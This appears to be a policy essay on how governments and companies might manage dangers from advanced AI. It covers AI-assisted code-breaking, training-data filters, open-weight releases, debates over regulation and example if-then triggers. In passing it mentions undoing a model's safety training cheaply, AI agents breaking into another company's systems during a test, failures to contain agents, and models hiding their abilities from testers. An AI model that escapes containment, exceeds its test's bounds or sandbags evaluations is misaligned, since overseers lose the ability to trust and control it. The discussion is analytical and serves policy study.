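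Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work needed to break it, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. A scheme meant to take 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break would then take 2<sup>64</sup>, which is about 18 quintillion times fewer and within reach of a rich organisation. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

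The result was about as good as defence can get, but the case was easy. Nobody's bank or passport relied on HAWK, so although the designers lost years of work when it was withdrawn, no users were left exposed. The people who found the flaw wanted it fixed and could publish it at once. When a scheme is already in use, publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and the danger lasts until the owner of every affected device has replaced it, which some owners never do.

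RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used encryption methods, shows how a risk can persist because people are slow to apply a known remedy. PostQuantum.com reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to break an 896-bit RSA number, a public record. Weis said that many organisations with large stocks of AI chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Cryptographers have known the remedy for more than a decade. Under American standards, federal agencies were to stop signing with 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013, but some old equipment still depends on them.

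Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI #192* that friendly testers have carried out most of the important recent hacks so far, which is why the hacks have not done major damage. He thinks the world is "playing on borrowed time". In one case, testers used flaws in other companies' products to get into the Slack workspace where Anthropic's staff exchange messages, which shows that even an organisation with some of the best AI models depends on software it doesn't control.

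Defense looks harder in biology than in software. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that investing in defensive technology can make a light-touch policy safe, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. They are not neutral, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prepare for a worldwide halt to advanced AI. But their point about biology is hard to dispute. A company can send a software patch to a billion phones overnight, but vaccinating a country takes far longer, as the swine flu campaign showed.

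Defenders would have to succeed in each important field, since strong cryptography doesn't protect people from a biological virus. Fixes would also have to reach users before attackers get models of similar quality. In computer security, losses from attacks would show whether fixes were arriving in time within months of attackers getting such models. People could repair much of the damage, though not all of it if the targets included hospitals. In biology, the first visible sign of failure might be an outbreak.

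### Moonshot's filter and the pressure to keep up

Companies sometimes make their products less dangerous even when no law requires it. They may fear lawsuits, want to attract cautious customers or share the public's worries. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent.

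Moonshot deserves credit for accepting a worse score, but the filter cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because hacking mostly requires understanding software. A model that can read a large program and find its bugs has learned much of what an attacker needs, even if it has never seen a hacking manual. Removing everything useful to hackers would probably ruin the model's programming ability, which many customers pay for.

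Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing relevant documents from the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological threat text, totalling 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and lost little of their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

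American companies have also made sacrifices for safety. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos and support for California's SB 53 cost the company money. Mowshowitz reproduces this defence, which Amodei wrote in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy.

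Calvin had listed reasons for doubt. Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. It had also adopted a second safety framework that, according to Calvin, contained no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic influences the industry by showing that a leading company can be responsible, which works far better if it stays in the lead. This is probably partly true, but a company that reasons this way has a motive to give up any safeguard that would make it fall behind.

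Developers' good intentions may not be enough to reduce the risks. Suppose that delaying a model for three months of safety work would cost its developer $2 billion in profit and save the public $10 billion in expected harm, of which the developer would otherwise have to pay $1 billion in damages. The delay is well worth it for society but loses the company $1 billion. If a rival releases an equally risky model during those three months, the first company still loses its customers and much of the harm happens anyway. Companies could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so even a voluntary pause might need a government's permission.

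Companies can therefore be expected to restrain themselves where doing so costs them little or where customers want it. Self-restraint could replace regulation only if every company near the frontier practiced it, because one exception is enough to make a dangerous capability available. Outsiders can see fairly quickly when a company drops a public safeguard, since testers examine each new release, but they are much less likely to notice when it weakens its internal precautions. If a company that runs its models on its own servers fails to restrain itself, a government can still order it to change the models.

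### Released weights and the time they leave

Moonshot gave up the ability to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the model's weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model without contacting its developer. The developer can delete its own copy or revoke the licence, but neither stops a copy from running on someone else's machine. The largest models need expensive hardware and won't run on most laptops, but anyone can rent a server by the hour.

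People can also change a model after downloading it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that they could undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. Moonshot's filter should be harder to reverse than safety training, because it removed material instead of training the model to withhold it. But the filtered model already scored 81 percent, and a determined user can train it further.

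Releasing a model's weights has benefits. Independent researchers can study the model, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' data to another company. Security teams can also adapt it to search their own systems for flaws. These benefits are easy to see at release, but the harm may depend on an ability that nobody has found yet.

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

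Suppose a closed model shows in January that it can give serious help in attacking a power grid. Its developer can block such requests or take the model down. If open models are six months behind in this skill, people will be able to download a similar one in July, without the block. Until then, grid operators can find and repair their weaknesses, and a government can decide whether anyone may publish such a model. The government would act in time if it moved as quickly as the Commerce Department did on Mythos, but not if it took as long as California did to replace its vetoed bill. With a gap of three months, it would barely have time for an emergency order.

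These gaps are averages, so an open model could catch up sooner in one dangerous skill than in others. Theft could remove the gap. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights. But companies have their strongest models for some time before releasing them, so a government that learns of a dangerous ability during internal testing has longer to prepare.

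Publishing the weights of a dangerous model can sharply raise the lock-in share from the earlier worked example in one day. A government that waits for proof of harm can then restrict the next model, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

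## The arguments over leaving transformative AI alone

Most people who favour restraint in AI policy still want governments to enforce existing law, watch for trouble and respond when it appears. Few want them to do nothing. Their opponents doubt that governments will notice trouble in time, or that companies will behave well until then.

### Regulating before anyone knows what to fix

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on the potential disruption from AI, as Guggenheim reported in *AI & Tech Brief* (2026). They wanted policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails and institutions" to steer AI towards helping workers. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, objected in a Cato Institute podcast that the signatories admitted they did not know what AI would do but wanted to steer it anyway. Economists normally ask anyone who proposes a regulation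 to identify a market failure, show that the regulation would fix it, and consider how the regulation might fail. Cochrane thought nobody had even identified a market failure. American unemployment was 4.1 percent, and if AI did destroy jobs, governments could respond when the losses appeared.

This is a good argument where jobs are concerned. Daron Acemoglu, whose model of slow adoption was discussed earlier, told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That would be roughly 16 million American jobs, or about 130,000 a month if the losses were spread evenly. American employers already lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The extra losses would hurt, especially if they fell on a few occupations or towns, but a government would see them in the statistics and could still help.

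Cochrane extends the argument to dangers such as cyberattacks. He points out that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, and no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. The American government did leave flying mostly alone until 1926, when it began to license pilots and inspect aircraft, partly because the industry wanted it to. But early plane crashes killed few people who weren't on board, so the country could tolerate learning from them. Cyberattacks can harm outsiders, which answers Cochrane's question about market failure. Economists call such harm an externality, and it is the textbook market failure. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test, but OpenAI's agents broke into its systems anyway.

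Cochrane is more persuasive about the danger of making companies get approval before they release a model. Chatbots are a means of communication, and he expects a regulator to begin by asking a chatbot who really won the 2020 election. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid would not raise this problem. But the American government keeps its current tests secret, so outsiders can't be sure what it is testing for.

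Anthony Finkelstein, a British software engineer who blogs as prof serious, makes a narrower case in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026). He accepts strict rules, including criminal penalties, for dangers that engineers can analyse. He objects to rules for harms that people can only guess at, because they prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty used to justify them. Companies also build their products around a rule, so repealing it later may not undo its effects.

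Finkelstein would prefer an "observatory" with access to relevant data and to reports of accidents and near misses. It would have direct contact with bodies that could quickly restrict a use or order changes to a system. Companies now decide most of what outsiders see, so the observatory would probably need its own law. His plan is an alternative to detailed safety rules, but it still requires the government to act.

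Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser also worry about fixing the wrong problem. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that the authorities once feared train passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But they compare waiting for certainty to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision", they write, because society adapts to the technology in the meantime. They also reject the idea that a government has only one chance to get the rules right, arguing that it can change them as it learns.

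They admit that this is harder than it sounds, because rules tend to stay in place even when new evidence undermines them. Their reply to Finkelstein therefore depends on having a good way to revise rules, such as an expiry date.

### When companies hold the evidence

A government that waits for evidence assumes that somebody will produce it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had caused it, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can count a model's openly racist statements more easily than its subtler associations, and they can't measure a kind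 of disaster that has not yet happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence in AI policy with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic steps. They ask the reader to tell these passages apart from one in a 2024 letter by members of Congress against California's SB 1047. They also report that five of the seventeen authors of a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies.

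The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that it usually is one. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence, whereas people who say there is little direct evidence about AI catastrophes are right. Leaded petrol is a closer parallel, because for decades hardly anyone except the industry paid for research on its long-term effects.

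Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule would produce the missing information.

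They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering the most advanced models, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. By February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. California has since added versions of a few. They answer the objection that such rules would lead to heavier ones by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that heavier rules were necessary. That is a little too trusting, since policymakers also act on bad headlines, but withholding the information would hardly improve their judgement.

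### Existing law and self-policing

Supporters of existing law make the strong point that it does not require anyone to predict the future. A court can ask whether a company took reasonable care even if no legislator had imagined the product. Winter and Bullock give an example of what existing law leaves out. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, many of them critical. If a company had released a similarly capable model to the public without warning, it would probably have broken no law, though it could have done great damage.

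When victims do sue, the courts need documents. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design fault may later persuade a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, Ford's internal papers helped a passenger who was badly burned in a Pinto win the case. Casper and colleagues want to remove the incentive to stay silent by requiring developers to document risks and letting courts compare one company's precautions with another's. This modest rule could make existing law work better, so people who trust the courts have good reason to support it.

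The argument for self-policing is that companies understand their models best and can change them fastest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top".

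Setting an example probably works for practices that attract good staff at little cost. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued more sceptically in his 2023 book *Techlash* that the companies behind a powerful technology write its rules to suit themselves until the government steps in. Winter and Bullock add that a group of developers might write better safety standards than any government could, but could not force its members to obey them. Amodei's essay asks for legislation, so he evidently agrees that example is not enough.

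### The race with China

For many American politicians, the decisive argument is that China will keep developing AI even if the United States slows down. If an authoritarian state built transformative AI first, it might gain military and economic power that no later law could take away. Safety rules that slowed American companies would then have made the world more dangerous. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

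Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, breaks the argument for deregulating AI in order to be first into three premises and disputes all of them. The premises are that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers.

On the first premise, Abiri cites a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. The three-month gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed model suggests that leads are still short.

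But a short lead could become much more valuable if AI takes over AI research. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of a Chinese rival when its models double its pace of progress. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the American company has made as much progress as it used to make in six months. The rival is still three months behind, but the difference in ability has doubled. Abiri is right that nobody has shown that leads last, but the evidence from 2024 can't rule out a lasting lead later.

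Whether the second premise holds depends heavily on the rule. China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. According to Abiri, this delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. Much of the Chinese system controls political content, so this case shows that Beijing will accept delay to keep political control, but not that it would do so for safety.

Abiri also cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision. Firms that completed it successfully received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with. A better example is the US Food and Drug Administration. Its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let it charge industry fees and set fixed deadlines, so money and deadlines clearly help. Even so, a ten-month review would last more than three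 times as long as a three-month lead, whereas filing a safety report would take up very little of that lead.

The third premise is the weakest. Rivals can steal a model or reproduce it within months, so a country that races ahead also helps its enemies get the same abilities sooner. Abiri expects this to matter first for hacking and propaganda, then for biological weapons, and eventually for systems that no country can control. Building such a system first does not help a country if nobody can control it.

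Amodei shares the fear of authoritarian states but still wants to slow down at home, while keeping American controls on chip exports and negotiating with China about safety. The White House has already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A country with a three-month lead could spend one of those months on testing and still be ahead. The race argument is therefore a reason to protect the lead and avoid long unilateral delays, but not a reason to reject rules that delay development by a few weeks.

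### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *The Lord of the Rings*, Treebeard, a walking tree, takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to him. By November 2026 Amodei had stopped asking only for transparency and proposed a law with five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
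3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human restraint.
5. The government would help to set the pace of the most advanced work, with power to block risky training.

Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, might let authoritarian states build AI first, and would postpone great benefits. He believes that companies can build AI safely, but that they are now in the most dangerous period and should slow down during it.

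The newest idea is a speed limit. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, a company with a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic wants the law to impose this wait. It has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and has delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its voluntary wait is probably shorter because its rivals would not be waiting too, and the difference gives a rough idea of how cautious a company can be on its own.

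Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation for its own benefit. Suspicion of the companies extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

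Regulatory capture is a real danger, and Cochrane explains in the Cato Institute podcast why AI companies might want it. A company that spends $100 billion on a model that will be out of date in months has most to fear from a newcomer that builds on its ideas cheaply. Rules can keep newcomers out because many compliance costs are fixed. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. A speed limit could also keep the leading companies ahead, since a rival with a better method would have to wait before using it to overtake them.

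However, the largest companies would bear most of the burden if the law exempted smaller ones. A speed limit would also most restrict the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though a single day's price is poor evidence.

Amodei's motives don't determine whether the rules are good. Congress could deal with most of the problem by exempting small developers, letting an agency with no ties to the industry write the definitions, and making the law expire unless a later Congress renews it. Sacks's charge is a good reason to take those precautions, but it doesn't justify passing no law, because the companies already write their own rules when there is none.

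### Who bears the risk of waiting

A shop that put off its year 2000 repairs mainly risked its own accounts, while a company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk. Guggenheim describes many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires or multimillionaires. They share the danger with everyone else but receive an unusually large part of the reward. A nurse in Nairobi may benefit from cheap medical advice from AI, but she doesn't own shares in these companies and can't vote in the country that regulates them.

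Winter and Bullock conclude that companies should not weigh the risks and benefits alone, because a for-profit company puts its shareholders first. A government that holds back without debating the question in effect leaves that judgment to the companies.

Nobody asked the people whom a delay would harm either. Amodei went into AI hoping to cure diseases, and a patient who dies before a treatment arrives has lost as much as the victim of an attack. If AI will lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, a law that delays them by three months would lead to 250,000 deaths. The law would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The estimate of 250,000 deaths is probably too high, because slowing the most advanced models would not stop researchers from using the existing ones.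 Still, supporters of delay need to estimate how much safer it would make people, and their opponents need to account for the risk of waiting to regulate.

A government can't get the consent of everyone AI might affect. It can decide openly, through officials voters can remove, and explain the decision. That is much less than consent, and it does nothing for a nurse in Nairobi whose government may have no influence over the company building the AI.

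### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. It is radical because they want governments to spend almost any amount of money and effort on it. Their three groups of measures would give governments information, expertise and authority.

The information would come partly from company reports. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department roughly once every few months about matters such as safety tests and the protection of model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The rule was dropped after Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock propose keeping sensitive reports confidential and publishing the rest,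 so that academics and charities could help check it. Auditors would later verify that companies followed their own safety plans.

They also want to protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk. A bill from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who reported a substantial and specific danger to the right agency, even if no one had broken a law. The broader protection matters because a company can legally do something very dangerous, as the Mythos example showed.

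Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. In Europe, they would speed up hiring and resist pressure to balance staff nationalities.

Independence may be as hard to secure as talent. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, commented that the ruling makes it very difficult to build an expert staff that can test ideas freely.

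Under the heading of authority, Winter and Bullock want rules that a government can adjust quickly. They use SB 1047 as a warning. The bill set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model. That figure leaves out much of the cost of development, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. An agency could have updated the definition without a new law. For the same reason, they would not override state laws until a federal rule was ready to replace them. They would also help companies protect their model weights, because a government can't control a stolen model.

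The argument for spending without limit goes too far. Winter and Bullock write that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing is worth its cost, because the stakes are so high. That reasoning would justify almost any programme, including two that work against each other. Money may be plentiful, but the few people who understand both AI and government can't do everything at once, so a government still has to choose between programmes.

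The larger gap in these proposals is government authority. They describe what a government should know in far more detail than what it should be able to do, and mostly leave stronger measures to a later decision. A regulator that has to ask Congress for new powers first may get them too late, as happened with credit default swaps.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, would go more slowly still. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of some form of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. But he thinks early rules would push society down a path that it could not easily leave. A law written to prevent rogue AI, for instance, might hurt open models, which could turn out to be the best protection against a few companies becoming too powerful. Ball added that open models might also turn out to be terrible,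 and that nobody knows enough yet to say.

He therefore supports small steps that would be useful in many possible futures. He opposed SB 1047 but backed SB 53 a year later, after a new generation of models had impressed him. He also accepts that markets and insurance may not deal well with rare catastrophes. One cheap measure he cites is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for a dangerous virus. If they screen only pieces longer than 50 letters of genetic code, a criminal can order pieces of 49 and join them, so he would add other defences such as monitoring for outbreaks.

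Ball's willingness to change his mind is a good model for a government that waits. But his caution about open models has a flaw, because companies will keep publishing weights that nobody can recall while governments decide.

### Acting too late or too readily

A government that has prepared to act still has to know when to act. Another reader of Bullock approved of separating the power to act from the decision to use it, but thought the decision would be the harder problem.

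Events in the summer of 2026 support that worry. LawAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks. If asked in 2023 to imagine a clear warning, many people might have described something similar. But each incident had its own explanation, such as a badly configured test, and Congress passed no general law. People adjust their idea of what is normal. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year.

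The opposite danger is that a well-equipped regulator will look for reasons to use its powers, which Winter and Bullock call the problem of giving the government a hammer. They answer that powers to collect information are hard to abuse and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They are less comfortable with emergency powers, because they think the Department of War abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to cut a company off from defence contracts or force it to change a model. Winter and Bullock do not recommend wider emergency powers, and suggest instead that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

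Keeping the government unprepared would not solve this problem. The Commerce Department needed no new law to force Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, and its lack of preparation made it clumsier without making it more restrained. But preparation does create pressure to act. In the swine flu programme, state officials objected to a stockpile because their plans for mass vaccination were too far along to change. A government can resist such pressure more easily if it has said in advance what would make it act and what would make it stop.

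### What a workable trigger would specify

Winter and Bullock mention "if-then" rules, which depend on triggers, but do not give a worked example. The table gives one for a model that is dangerously good at hacking, using numbers that are only illustrative.

| What the trigger has to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | A model takes over a copy of a power company's network, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts |
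| Who looks for it | Independent testers, to whom developers must give full access before release |
| What follows | Nobody may publish the weights of a model that passes the test, and grid operators get supervised access to one so that they can find their weaknesses |
| How fast | Within seven days, under a law that already exists |
| How it ends | After six months, unless the regulator shows that operators need longer; developers can appeal to a court |
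| What happens if nobody can tell | The restriction applies if a developer refuses access, or if testers find that a model is hiding its abilities |

The trigger has to be an event that an optimist and a pessimist would report in the same way. A trigger such as "when AI becomes dangerous" would fail because people would argue about whether it had happened. Without the last row, a company could avoid the rule by making its model harder to test.

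The trigger also has to leave time for the response. If open models are six months behind in hacking, testing takes six weeks and the order takes one more week, grid operators have about 19 weeks to make repairs. If the gap is three months, they have only about six weeks. An American rule could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so for foreign models the main benefit would be the early start on repairs.

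No test for dangerous models is perfect, so the first response to an alarm should allow for error. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the alarms are false. If a single alarm led to a ban, most of the banned models would be harmless. If a second, independent test is equally accurate, about 40 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones fail both, but nearly a fifth of the dangerous models pass at least one. A sensible rule would therefore start with a mild measure, such as a short delay and a second test, and save severe measures for models that fail again.

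Whoever sets the threshold will sometimes need to change it, because tests go out of date. The change should be public and come before the next model's results are known. Otherwise a developer or a minister could raise the threshold whenever a model was about to cross it.

Amodei's speed limit avoids part of this difficulty because it does not depend on detecting danger. The wait begins whenever a company wants to use a much stronger model to build the next one, so a model can't escape it by behaving well in tests. The drawback is that safe models have to wait too. Someone also has to define "much stronger", and companies would have reason to release many small improvements instead of one large one. Lawmakers could limit that by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the full wait.
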